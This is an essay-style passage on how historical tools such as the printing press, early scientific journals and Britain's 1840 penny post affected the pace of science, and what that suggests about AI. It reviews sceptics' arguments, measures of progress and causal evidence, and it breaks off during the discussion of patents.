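# Tools that sped up scientific discovery, from printing to particle accelerators, and how AI compares

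## What it means for a tool to speed up science

Scientific tools are the instruments, techniques and systems that researchers use to observe, measure, calculate and communicate. They range from the printing press, which multiplied copies of a text, to the particle accelerator, which makes particles collide at high energy. Scientists and historians have long disagreed about how much credit for discovery belongs to tools and how much to ideas. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought tools mattered as much as ideas. In a talk that Rickard quotes in *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, he argued that new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools reveal things that nobody knew needed explaining.

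Artificial intelligence has made the old disagreement a practical one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman quotes and disputes this prediction in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Sceptics reply that scientists have already lived through one revolution in information technology, and that its effect is hard to find in the figures for scientific progress.

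### The sceptical argument

Computers, then databases, then the internet spread through research over half a century, until almost every laboratory used them. If such tools speed up science, some broad measure of progress should have jumped as they spread. Sceptics say none did. AI is another tool for handling information, so it will probably spread just as widely and leave those measures flat too.

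The evidence for the flat line is substantial. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that the yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, "by any available measure, has been constant or even slowing". Economists find a similar gap between research effort and results. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Ritter (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that postwar American data completely contradict a well-known model's prediction that economic growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Trend growth in output per person in the leading economy never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam engines, electricity,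 computers and the internet, and The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses this record to question hopes for AI.

Sceptics also have an explanation for why a good tool might not noticeably speed up science. Blekhman cites Amdahl's law, an engineering rule that speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part took. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes on winning grants (12 to 18 months from submission to award), getting ethics approval, breeding mice and waiting for them to age. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a related general model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity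 at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

Blekhman grants that computers did raise productivity in the wider economy. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains came in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work. A tool's lag is the time between when it becomes usable and the discoveries it makes possible. A complement is something else the tool needs before it can lead to those discoveries, such as better glass, a theory, a laboratory technique or an institution.

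William Herschel's discovery of infrared light took decades to become useful because it lacked complements, such as a theory that explained it. Herschel found infrared in 1800 with a prism and a row of thermometers. Astronomers did not detect it from any body other than the Sun until 1856, and the finding remained an oddity until James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light accounted for it around 1870, according to Astronomy's *Discovering the path to discovery* (2005). Modern equipment depends on more ordinary complements. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri, reviewing earlier waves of automation in science, include suitable buildings and skilled technicians among them. They add that laboratory robots take over chores such as pipetting but create new ones, because someone has to prepare the robots, supervise them and check the data.

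The weakest step in the argument is inferring from a flat line that a tool is ineffective, because the aggregate figures don't show what would have happened without the tool. Each doubling for the chips that Bloom and colleagues studied now takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did, but those researchers have computers, and no number of engineers could lay out a modern processor without them. If problems got harder while tools got better, the two trends could cancel and produce the flat line that sceptics point to. Failing institutions could also cancel the gains. Ritter reports that the White House science office appears to favour that explanation, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make.

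Aggregate data can hide large effects. Economists had found no macroeconomic trace of the printing press, yet Dittmar, in *Information technology and economic change*, found that European cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. City growth is not scientific discovery, however. And anyone can defend any tool by saying that things would have been worse without it, so sceptics are entitled to ask for cases where someone can check that claim.

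### What the measures of scientific pace miss

Any claim that a tool sped up science needs a measure of progress, and every available measure has flaws. "You should run away from single numbers all the time," advises the information scientist Vincent Larivière, quoted by Curry (2026) in *Meta Morsels 3*. Measurement is difficult partly because people mean different things by progress. Flanagan and colleagues complain that people debating scientific productivity switch between output per scientist, the rate of important discoveries and the number of successful innovations. In one expert survey they cite, 15% of respondents thought research productivity had declined over the past decade, and more than half thought it had increased.

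Even precise data can support opposite conclusions about whether progress is slowing. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Progress was therefore constant in bushels, but the percentage growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year because the same 1.5 bushels were added to a larger harvest.

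The most direct measure is a count of discoveries, taken from an encyclopaedia or an expert's list. The count depends on who draws up the list, a minor discovery counts as much as a great one, and recent discoveries are undercounted because their importance takes time to show. Clancy describes a variant by Cauwels and Sornette, who counted celebrated physicists and life scientists instead. The number of these scientists relative to the population rose from 1750 until about 1950 and then fell. But the reference works they used stop in 2008, and science has become a team activity, which makes it harder to credit an idea to one famous person.

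Papers are much easier to count, but the count is much less informative because it doesn't measure what the average paper is worth. According to Clancy, output per author held steady through the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025) cites Larivière's estimate that it roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023.

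Patents and economic growth also lead to different conclusions about whether ideas are becoming scarce. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research input, but that their growth, after allowing for patents, has declined. Growth is an indirect measure of science in any case. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, also falls when consumers spend more on services or workers move house less often.

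Citation measures take the judgement of other scientists into account, but they don't show why those scientists cite a paper. The most disputed measure is the disruption index, or CD index, which Curry and Waltman (2026) explain in *Disruption eruption*. A paper's score moves towards +1 if later papers cite it without also citing its references, which suggests that it broke with earlier work. The score moves towards −1 if later papers cite it alongside its references, in which case it counts as consolidating earlier work. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average score fell steeply between 1945 and 2010, and their finding became central to the argument that science is slowing.

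Critics say missing references in old database records produced almost the whole decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where the critics work, announced their result in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*. Park and colleagues replied in August 2026 that the decline survives in the critics' own dataset and statistical model, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), inventories 105 studies and finds a decline in the large majority, including some that use no citations. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors.

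So the trend may well be real, but it may not be a trend in innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) took a published ranking of countries by their share of disruptive papers and filled in the missing labels. The leaders were Iraq, with 57.5%, and Nigeria, with 56%; China had 26.9%. The New World's *Critical Mass* points out that the index also gives a low score to the 2021 paper on predicting protein structures with AI that led to a Nobel Prize. An index that produces these results cannot support the claim that computers did nothing for science.

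Nobel Prizes in science single out work that experts consider great, but their number stays roughly the same whether or not discovery is booming, so analysts look at the age of the winning work instead. Clancy calculates that the share of awards for work from the preceding 20 years fell from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50%. Either great discoveries have become rarer or recognition has become slower, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which.

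Salaries and careers are more indirect measures. If scientists' pay rises after a new tool arrives, employers may value scientists' knowledge more, but a shortage of scientists would also raise pay. Career success can mislead too, because what helps a scientist may not help science. *AI won't fix a broken system*, in The Biologist, reports that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, collect nearly five times the citations and advance faster, while the range of topics under study shrinks.

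### Opening a domain and speeding up work

Even a perfect measure would leave a problem, because tools can affect science in two different ways. A domain-opening tool lets researchers observe or compute what no amount of effort could reach before. A dental X-ray, for example, shows decay between teeth and under fillings that a dentist could not see with a mirror. A work-speeding tool lets researchers do faster or more cheaply what they could already do. The search function in a word processor is an example, since a reader with enough time could find every mention of a name by eye.

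Many tools both speed up existing work and open new domains. A computer adds up columns of figures that clerks used to add. It also forecasts tomorrow's weather, which clerks working through the same equations by hand would finish long after tomorrow. Because enough extra speed can open a new domain, it usually makes more sense to ask how much each effect contributed than to assign the tool to one category.

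The sceptics' precedents are mostly tools that replaced older methods. Computing did open domains, but databases largely replaced card indexes and e-mail largely replaced letters, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when a tool shows scientists something new. In a 1981 article, *Physicists and astronomy*, Harwit suggested that physicists do most for astronomy when they bring tools that "open domains inaccessible to traditionally trained astronomers". He also cautioned that a "novel instrument quickly exhausts its capacity for discovery". The slowdown that comes when a tool has delivered most of what it can is called saturation.

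### A small model

Some simple arithmetic, offered as an illustration and not as a description of any real field, shows how much the route matters. Suppose that

yearly discoveries = r × (S − D)

Here S is the pool of reachable discoveries, made or not, that existing tools could in principle deliver. D is the number researchers have already made, and r is the share of the remainder they find each year. A work-speeding tool raises r, while a domain-opening tool raises S.

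In a mature field with S = 100, D = 90 and r = 5%, ten discoveries remain and researchers make 0.5 a year. Doubling r raises that to 1 a year, while doubling S raises it to 5.5, because 110 discoveries then remain. In a new field, where D = 0, researchers start at 5 a year and either doubling raises that to 10, but the rate then falls faster if r was doubled.

| | Mature field, first year | Fresh field, first year | Fresh field, year 21 | Fresh field, total after 20 years |
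|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 64 |
| r doubled | 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 88 |
| S doubled | 5.5 | 10 | 3.6 | 128 |

Doubling r only exhausts the pool sooner. From the fourteenth year on, the field with the faster tool makes fewer discoveries a year than it would have without it, because so few remain. A historian who looked only at those later years would conclude that the tool had slowed the field down. The mature field suggests another explanation for the sceptics' flat line. If computers doubled r where most of the pool was already gone, they added half a discovery a year, which is too little to show up in any aggregate.

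Harwit tried to estimate S for astronomy by treating discovery like collecting baseball cards. Early in the season nearly every card is new, but as duplicates pile up, the collector can use the rate of new cards to estimate the size of the full set, as *Astronomy* explains. *Astronomy’s upper bounds* (Moran, 2022) gives Harwit's latest figures as about 60 kinds of cosmic phenomena found out of roughly 100. In the 1980s, Harwit and Roger Hildebrand estimated that about a tenth to a third had been found, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?* These estimates are rough, and few other fields have any.

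The model leaves out a lot. Findings raise new questions, so S can grow as D does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that science isn't running out of easy problems, because better tools and understanding keep creating whole fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, each with easy problems of its own. Discoveries also differ in importance, and one might outweigh the other 99. Finally, r depends on the number of researchers as well as their tools, so growth in the workforce can be mistaken for an improvement in tools.

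### What a counter-example must show

To answer the sceptics, a historical case needs three things that the aggregates lack. The first is a measure with values from before and after the tool was introduced. The most useful measure is a rate of discovery, such as the number of new moons found per decade, because a claim like "astronomy flourished" is too vague to test. The second is a reason to credit the tool rather than something else that changed in the same years, such as funding. The third is evidence that the gain was large, since a real gain of 2% would not refute the sceptics' argument.

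Credit is easiest to assign when a tool opened a domain, because without it nobody could have made the findings until someone built a rival instrument. When a tool sped up work, researchers might have made the same findings later without it, so the evidence has to come from comparing people or places that had the tool with others that did not.

The standard method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places a tool affected with the change in places it did not. If yearly findings rise by 30 in cities with the tool and by 10 in cities without it, the tool's estimated effect is 20. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, a condition called "parallel trends" that *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines formally. Researchers usually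 check that the groups moved together before the tool arrived, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that their trends can still diverge afterwards for reasons unrelated to the tool.

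## The printing press

By about 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, was printing books with movable metal type. Movable type consists of separate letters that a printer arranges into a page, inks, presses onto paper and then rearranges for the next page. Europeans already printed from carved wooden blocks, but carving a page took much longer than setting one. Gutenberg's main advance was a hand mould for casting letters quickly and in large numbers.

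The printing press resembles the computers and databases in the sceptical argument because it copies and spreads information but doesn't produce new observations. A scribe with enough time could have copied almost any text that a press printed, so printing mainly sped up work that people could already do. This makes its effect on science hard to prove, but also makes it a close precedent for AI as the sceptics describe it.

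### What changed for a scholar

The most obvious effect of printing was to make books cheaper. Scribes' labour made up about two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript book, and scribes who wrote faster wrote less legibly. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019) estimates that 200 pages of text cost nearly 100 days of an unskilled worker's wages in the 1460s and less than one day's by 1600.

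The number of copies grew too. *Historic trends in book production*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in technology, estimates that Western European book output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. Annual growth therefore rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%. It is fairly certain that growth sped up, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the manuscript figures are based on a sample of surviving manuscripts and many corrections. The study's summary also mistakenly dates the press to 1492, although its main text gives about 1439.

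Printed copies were also more alike. A scribe copying a table of star positions could get any digit wrong, and the next scribe would copy that error and add others. A printer could make the same error, but it would usually appear in every copy, so any owner could find it and the printer could correct it in the next edition. Printing helped even more with diagrams, maps and pictures of plants, because few scribes could draw them accurately.

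Cheap copies also let a scholar own several authoritative books and compare them. In 1543 the anatomist Andreas Vesalius published a book on the human body that listed errors in Galen, the ancient physician whose work had been the standard text. A reader who owned both could check one against the other without visiting a distant library.

### Eisenstein's argument and Johns's objection

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein used these changes to help explain modern science. Eudaemonist's reading notes, *The Printing Revolution*, list wide dissemination, identical maps and diagrams, and the systematic cataloguing of data among the features of what Eisenstein called print culture. The most important feature for science was "typographical fixity", the power of print to preserve a text unchanged. Scholars who relied on manuscripts spent much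 of their effort recovering scattered fragments of earlier work. Once a work was in print, each generation could correct it and build on it. Eisenstein called fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted in A Working Library).

In a 1977 lecture, Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing was only one of the causes of both the Protestant Reformation and the rise of modern science (quoted in Williams, 2004, *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*).

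Adrian Johns, another historian, attacked the idea of fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printed books were often unreliable, and printers pirated them freely. No two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio were alike, according to The Austin Chronicle's review of the book. The astronomer Tycho Brahe escaped piracy and textual corruption only by controlling every step from writing to distribution. Eisenstein had used Brahe as an example of what print could do, but Johns used him to show how much work an author had to do before print could be trusted. According to Kirkus Reviews, Johns conceded that print had some stabilising effect but thought piracy undermined the authority of printed books.

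Johns argues that people made print reliable through customs, reputations and rules. In a review of a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, Johns (2006) endorsed the view that standardisation is a cultural achievement, with the press as one contributor. Readers in the 16th and 17th centuries worried that presses were multiplying errors, and many of the effects that people now credit to Gutenberg came only after long experimentation with the craft.

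Eisenstein replied to Johns in 2002, in an exchange that Williams describes. She thought they agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but objected that he treated the shift from script to print as inconsequential. She also accused him of jumping across centuries and merging the spread of printing shops in the 1400s with the industrial presses of four hundred years later. Johns answered that the coming of print was among the most important episodes in Western history and that he meant his book to supplement hers. Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early books, reports that most specialists nevertheless think Johns discredited her thesis.

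The dispute matters less for the speed of science than that verdict suggests. Printing only needed to be better than hand copying to help scholars, and even a pirated edition with fifty mistakes reached people who would otherwise never have seen the text. Johns's evidence matters more for timing. If readers needed customs for deciding which books to trust, those customs were a complement to printing, and its benefits should have arrived slowly. But neither historian measured how fast science moved.

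### Professors' pay

Dittmar tried to measure it using scholars' pay. The study, marked as preliminary, uses 8,357 salary records from seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599, each giving one professor's pay for one year. Town and state officials kept these payrolls for their own purposes both before and after printing, so the records don't depend on which authors became famous.

The study also tracks book prices. Many of the figures come from Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, who bought books in 41 European cities and recorded what he paid for each. Across 1,474 sales between 1460 and 1618, prices per page fell by 2.4% a year relative to wages, which halves them about every 29 years. Prices still fell by about 1.8% a year after adjusting for format, illustrations and subject, so books became cheaper mainly because the same kind of book cost less to print.

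Professors' pay had been stable before printing and then rose sharply. Between 1450 and 1474, the median professor earned 0.94 times a skilled worker's wage. The ratio rose to 1.36 in 1475–99 and 2.07 by 1525–49. Skilled workers' pay relative to unskilled workers' hardly changed over the same period, so the increase wasn't part of a general rise in pay for skill.

Science professors gained the most. Dittmar counts anatomy, astronomy, botany, mathematics, medicine and natural philosophy as sciences, and law, theology, rhetoric and classical languages among the other subjects.

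| Average pay, in multiples of a skilled worker's wage | 1400–1474 | 1475–1599 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 2.07 | 3.90 | 1.83 |
| Other professors | 1.76 | 2.91 | 1.15 |

The simple difference-in-differences is 1.83 minus 1.15, or about two-thirds of a skilled worker's yearly wage. Controlling for university, faculty and period, Dittmar estimates that science professors' relative pay rose by about 25% in the first quarter-century after 1475, with no significant trend towards science beforehand.

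The share of Italian university courses on scientific subjects was falling slowly before printing and rose afterwards. Pay and the supply of teaching rose together, which suggests higher demand rather than a shortage of teachers. Among 21,586 graduates of German universities, the chance of having a recorded scientific career also began to rise after printing. However, career records survive for only about a third of these graduates, and the scientific category includes town doctors and court astrologers.

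Professors who published probably earned more because print built their reputations. Authors earned little from sales because rival printers copied their books, but even a pirated book made its author known to universities and princes. Galileo rushed his telescope findings into print in 1610 for fear that someone else would publish first. In Dittmar's data, an additional scientific or mathematical publication was associated with a pay rise of more than 60% for Italian professors and 22% for German ones. These figures are rough because most professors never published, and incomplete names in the Italian records make it hard to match people to books.

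The timing rules out several rival explanations. Pay rose before Columbus reached the Americas in 1492 and decades before Martin Luther began the Reformation in 1517. Humanism, the revival of classical learning, was already under way, but it had been raising the relative pay of teachers of rhetoric and Greek. After printing arrived, relative pay shifted towards science.

Dittmar's comparison cannot distinguish the effect of printing from that of anything else that favoured science teachers at the same time. Printing reached Rome in the late 1460s and other Italian cities in the 1470s, so no group of universities went without it for long, and the subjects Dittmar compares within universities all had access to printed books. War may have contributed to the pattern in the arts faculties, which taught astronomy and mathematics. Science teachers' pay there began to rise faster than other teachers'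 pay only in the early 1500s, when Italian rulers at war wanted mathematicians who understood cannon and fortifications.

Even if printing caused the whole rise, higher pay doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The records show that universities bought more scientific teaching and paid more for it. A popular lecturer on Galen could earn a high salary without finding anything new.

### Counting discoveries

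Dittmar attempted a direct count of discoveries and inventions, as an initial illustration of continuing research. The count uses a 1908 German handbook by Ludwig Darmstaedter that lists 1,323 major discoveries and technical inventions between 1200 and 1650. The number per period was low and flat until 1450, then grew steadily. A count of active scientists from a 19th-century biographical dictionary follows the same pattern.

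A counter-example needs a before-and-after series like this one, but printing may have distorted it. A discovery printed in 1500 was far more likely to reach a 1908 handbook than one recorded in a single manuscript in 1400. Printers also chose which older manuscripts to publish, and many of the rest disappeared. Some of the rise after 1450 must therefore come from better survival of records, and nobody has measured how much.

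Comparing cities gives only weak evidence of the press's effect on science. Dittmar divided the histories of 2,202 European cities into half-centuries and asked which cities had an active scientist in each. After 1450, a university raised the chance by 18 percentage points more than it had before, and a royal court by 15 points more. Neither had made much difference before 1450. Counting innovations only in cities that adopted printing gives a similar result, which makes it less likely that the result arose because only printing cities left records. But these estimates measure how the effects of universities and courts changed after 1450. They can't isolate the effect of a press, because nearly all university cities had one.

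The network scientists C. Jara-Figueroa, Amy Yu and César Hidalgo faced the same difficulty in *How the medium shapes the message* (2019). Using nearly 50,000 biographies, they found that cities that adopted printing earlier were more likely to be the birthplaces of famous scientists and artists in the following years. Fame is a poor measure of discovery here, because a press can make people famous without making them more productive. The researchers themselves concluded that new communication technologies bias the historical record towards the achievements that suit those technologies.

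### Cities that printed

City populations don't depend on fame in this way. Dittmar's earlier study found that cities with early presses grew 60% faster. Printers may have moved to cities that were already promising, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing. Few people outside Mainz knew how to cast type, and the technique spread outwards from there. A city's distance from Mainz therefore helps predict when it got a press, but it did not predict growth before printing. Dittmar still found a large effect on growth when he used only the differences in adoption that distance explains.

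The effect of presses on city growth does not show up in national productivity or income. Printing may have been too small an industry to affect the national totals. It is also possible that cities with presses gained some of their people at the expense of cities without them, since more people died in early modern cities than were born there and growth came from migrants. In that case, the local effect would be real, but the effect on Europe as a whole would be much smaller than 60%.

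The growth also seems to have owed more to trade than to science. Ports with presses accounted for much of the advantage, and printers issued hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. High transport costs kept these benefits local. Carrying books about 360 km between French cities added 20% to their price.

In *Knowledge and Growth*, Queiró (2018) used library records of 5.5 million editions and reprints from ten countries between 1450 and 1800 to test which kinds of books were associated with city growth. Comparing each city with itself over time, Queiró found that populations tended to grow faster after cities printed more. After a century, a city fairly high in the ranking of book production would be about 19% larger than a similar city that printed nothing. Books on technology and finance had the strongest association with growth,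 while religion and literature, which made up most of the output, had no robust association.

Science books as a whole had no significant association with growth either. Chemistry and geology books did, probably because of chemical manufacturing and coal mining, but physics and astronomy books did not. The sceptics could cite this result, though it concerns the economic value of scientific books, not their value to scientists. An astronomy book that helped someone work out the orbit of Mars would not have drawn migrants to the city that printed it. The data are also limited, since only 12% of the records give a subject and Italy, where Dittmar's professors worked, is missing.

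### The lag to 1543

Historians often date the start of modern science to 1543, when Vesalius published on anatomy and Nicolaus Copernicus published the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. The lag between printing and that date is 93 years if counted from 1450, or 71 years if counted from 1472, when printing reached Padua, where Vesalius later taught.

Printing took time to affect science. Almost no scientific books were printed in the 1450s, and religious works made up as much as 80% of output in the first decade. In the early 1470s Italian printers flooded the market with classical and humanist texts, and competition then pushed them to look for other subjects. Even in the late 1500s only about 3% of printed books were scientific. Prices fell gradually too. At 2.4% a year, a book that cost 100 days' wages in 1460 would still have cost about 13 days' wages in 1543. The better-paid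 professors needed time to train students, and readers needed time to learn which printers to trust.

The length of the lag depends heavily on the landmark chosen. It is about 160 years for historians who treat Galileo's astronomy as the turning point, and about 25 for anyone who looks at professors' pay. People can also use a long lag to excuse any tool that has not yet produced results. That excuse is more justified for printing than for most tools, because pay, courses and prices all changed within a few decades. Someone assessing the press in 1500 could have observed those changes, long before the famous books appeared.

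### China and Korea

Movable type was not enough on its own to speed up science. China and Korea had it before Europe did, but neither went through a change in science like the one in Europe between 1450 and 1650. Chinese printers had used carved woodblocks since the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and in the 1040s an artisan named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Korean printers cast metal type at least as early as the 1300s. The oldest surviving book printed with it, a Buddhist text called the *Jikji*, dates from 1377.

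This is strong evidence against the claim that the technique works by itself. It is weaker evidence on whether printing helped in Europe, because movable type was a smaller improvement in China. Chinese woodblocks already produced cheap, uniform copies, including copies of diagrams, and a writing system with thousands of characters made type expensive to cast and slow to sort. European printers, by contrast, were replacing scribes. The closer Chinese parallel to Gutenberg is therefore the spread of woodblock printing several centuries earlier, but no one has salary or discovery records for that period to match the Italian ones.

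In Korea the royal court cast much of the type and decided what to print with it, while in Europe printing was a business from the start. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for the London School of Economics, found that the arrival of one more printing firm in a European city cut book prices there by 25%, and that competing printers looked for new kinds of content to sell.

European scholars could also move between employers. Galileo left a university post in Padua for the Medici court in Florence, and a ruler who disliked a theory could not suppress it in neighboring states. In *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, DeLong (2026) argues more generally that unified empires are good at absorbing improvements into "more of the same", while Europe's divided elites competed for status and had more to gain from being right. DeLong lists networks built on printing among several forces that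 reinforced each other, along with instrument-making crafts, a religious climate that often encouraged the study of nature, and institutions that helped people agree on what was true.

Europe's history supports the idea that printing and institutions depended on each other. Universities and rival courts had existed for centuries before 1450, but in Dittmar's city data they became associated with scientific activity only after printing arrived. The two East Asian countries differed from Europe in too many ways to show which missing complement to printing mattered most.

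## Learned journals and cheap post

Printed books could carry a finding across Europe, but they suited long, finished works. A scholar with a single new observation had to save it for a book, pay for a pamphlet or put it in a letter. The first scientific journals, founded in 1665, gave such results a regular outlet, and cheap postage later made it easier for scientists to discuss them.

### Letters, secrets and anagrams

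Before the first scientific journals appeared in 1665, scholars shared much of their work by letter. In the 1630s and 1640s Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris, corresponded with scholars across Europe and passed news between them. A letter could arrive within weeks, whereas a book might take years to write. But a letter reached only people the writer or a go-between knew, so a scholar outside that circle could spend years on a problem someone else had already solved.

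Some discoverers kept their methods secret. Mathematicians in 16th-century Italy challenged each other to public contests, and winning could help them get teaching posts, so a method that rivals lacked was valuable. Niccolò Tartaglia, who had found a way to solve a type of cubic equation, explained it to Gerolamo Cardano in 1539 only after Cardano promised not to publish it. Cardano later learned that another mathematician had found the method before Tartaglia, and he published it in 1545. Tartaglia accused him of breaking an oath.

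Anagrams let a discoverer claim a result without revealing it. In 1656 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens published his explanation of Saturn's strange appearance as an anagram, with the letters in alphabetical order. In 1659 he rearranged them into a Latin sentence describing a thin, flat ring that surrounds the planet without touching it. The anagram proved that he had the idea in 1656, but other astronomers could not use the idea until he revealed it.

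### Dates, short reports and a public record

The *Journal des sçavans* first appeared in Paris on 5 January 1665 and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London on 6 March, according to *The different models of scientific journals*. The Paris journal mostly reviewed new books, including works on law and church history. The London one was closer to a modern scientific journal. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society, a scientific society founded in 1660, founded it. He owned the journal himself, according to the University of St Andrews' *History of Philosophical Transactions*, and it consisted of extracts from letters, summaries of recent books, and accounts of observations and experiments. *Celebrating 350 years of Philosophical Transactions* (Partridge, 2015) mentions a spot in one of Jupiter's belts as one of the first volume's topics.

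Oldenburg already had a large network of correspondents, so the journal began largely as a way to print what they wrote. This could save a lot of time. Isaac Newton's letter to Oldenburg about colour, dated 6 February 1672, appeared in the issue dated 19 February. Critics soon replied in the journal, and Newton answered them there. His book on light, the *Opticks*, did not come out until 1704.

A dated report established priority as well as an anagram did, and it also told readers the result. Scientists could now protect a claim by publishing it, so they had less reason to keep it secret. But Robert Hooke, one of the Royal Society's leading experimenters, still announced the law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

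Back issues also gave scientists a public record to check and build on. In 1866 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley said that if every book except the *Philosophical Transactions* were destroyed, "the foundations of physical science would remain unshaken" (quoted in Dixon and Eaton, 2025, *Celebrating 360 years of Philosophical Transactions*). He was exaggerating, since many of the most important scientific works of the previous two centuries were books.

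### Why journals took a century to spread

Oldenburg and the editors who followed him chose the journal's contents largely by their own judgement. They had no system of peer review, or refereeing, in which other experts assess a paper before an editor publishes it, though Oldenburg is often credited with inventing it. In 1752 the Royal Society took over the journal and had a committee choose the papers. According to *Making public ahead of print*, the Society's meetings no longer included experiments by then, and members listened to papers instead, some of which later appeared in the journal. The Society began asking for written referees' reports in the early 1830s, and the University of St Andrews describes peer review there as systematic by the middle of the century. The journal *Nature* did not require it for every paper until 1973.

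The number of journals also grew slowly until about the 1770s, when independent editors started periodicals such as François Rozier's monthly in Paris (1771) and Lorenz Crell's chemistry journal in Germany (1778).

Part of the reason is that few people did science for a living in 1700, which limited the supply of papers and the number of subscribers. The *Philosophical Transactions* at first relied on Oldenburg's energy and contacts. It faltered after he died in 1677 and stopped for several years, and after 1752 it lost the Royal Society money for a long time. Scientific academies offered more prestige than an independent journal could, but they published thick volumes that often appeared years late. Rozier attracted authors by printing their work sooner. High postage made it expensive to gather news and distribute issues. Journals therefore depended on editors, paying readers and affordable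 post, although nobody has measured how much each mattered.

The first journals' effect on the rate of discovery is just as hard to measure. They appeared within a few years of the Royal Society and its French counterpart, while telescopes and microscopes were improving, so any increase in discoveries after 1665 has several possible causes. As with printing, better survival of records also distorts any before-and-after count. Later changes in the cost of communication provide much better evidence.

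### A penny to anywhere

By the 1830s British scientists had journals, referees and specialist societies, but exchanging letters was expensive. Postage depended on the number of sheets and the distance along the post roads, and the recipient usually paid. One sheet cost 4 pence for up to 15 miles and 9 pence for 80 to 120 miles. Michael Faraday, who worked on electricity and magnetism, left more than 4,900 surviving letters.

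On 10 January 1840 the Post Office replaced these charges with a single rate of one penny for a letter of up to half an ounce, sent anywhere in the United Kingdom. The postage on a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh fell from 39½ pence to 2 pence, or from at least 10% of a professor's daily pay to 1% or less. The number of letters posted in Great Britain rose from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840.

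Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues used this reform to test whether cheaper communication helps science in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (2022). They collected the 443 articles that the *Philosophical Transactions* published from 1830 to 1849 and kept the 389 whose authors lived in England, Wales or Scotland. Authors at the time cited people rather than particular papers, usually by printing a surname in capitals. The researchers therefore had to identify each person and search biographies, censuses and city directories to find where they lived. They placed authors and cited scientists on a map of 618 post offices and calculated what a letter between each pair of towns had cost before 1840.

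Postage fell more for longer distances in 1840 because the old charges rose with distance. A one-sheet letter travelling 10 miles became 3 pence cheaper, while one travelling 100 miles became 8 pence cheaper. An overall rise in citations after 1840 would prove little about postage, because railways or a growing scientific community could also explain it. But if postage had been holding scientists back, citations should have risen more between towns that got the bigger cut. Testing this is a difference-in-differences comparison in which every pair of towns got a cut, but some got a bigger one.

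The comparison also allows for changes that affected a whole town. If Cambridge scientists wrote more papers in the 1840s, their citations to every other town would rise, and the method removes that general increase. It also removes the general rise in citations to towns whose scientists became more famous. The remaining differences show whether citations shifted towards the places that had been expensive to write to.

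They did. Before the reform, a pair of towns with 10% higher postage had about 11% fewer citations, which corresponds to an elasticity of −1.20. After 1840 the link between the old postage and citations weakened by 0.83, so

share of the fall-off removed = 0.83 / 1.20 ≈ 70%

The remaining 30% probably reflects other obstacles that grow with distance, such as the difficulty of meeting in person. The 70% is a rough estimate because few pairs of towns had any citations between them. Given the reported margin of error on the 0.83, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to the entire fall-off. The main citation analysis doesn't adjust for how much railways shortened the journey between each pair of towns. Railways spread in the same years and may also have helped distant scientists most, so they could account for some of the effect.

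Even a precise figure would show only that scientists drew more on the work of distant colleagues, not that they discovered more. Hanlon and colleagues considered testing whether places with bigger price cuts produced more scientific articles, but 443 articles over twenty years were too few to test this.

They had more data on inventions, with 7,172 patents filed in England and Wales over the same period. A patent belongs to a town rather than a pair of towns, so they needed a measure of how easily the people of each town could correspond with everyone else:

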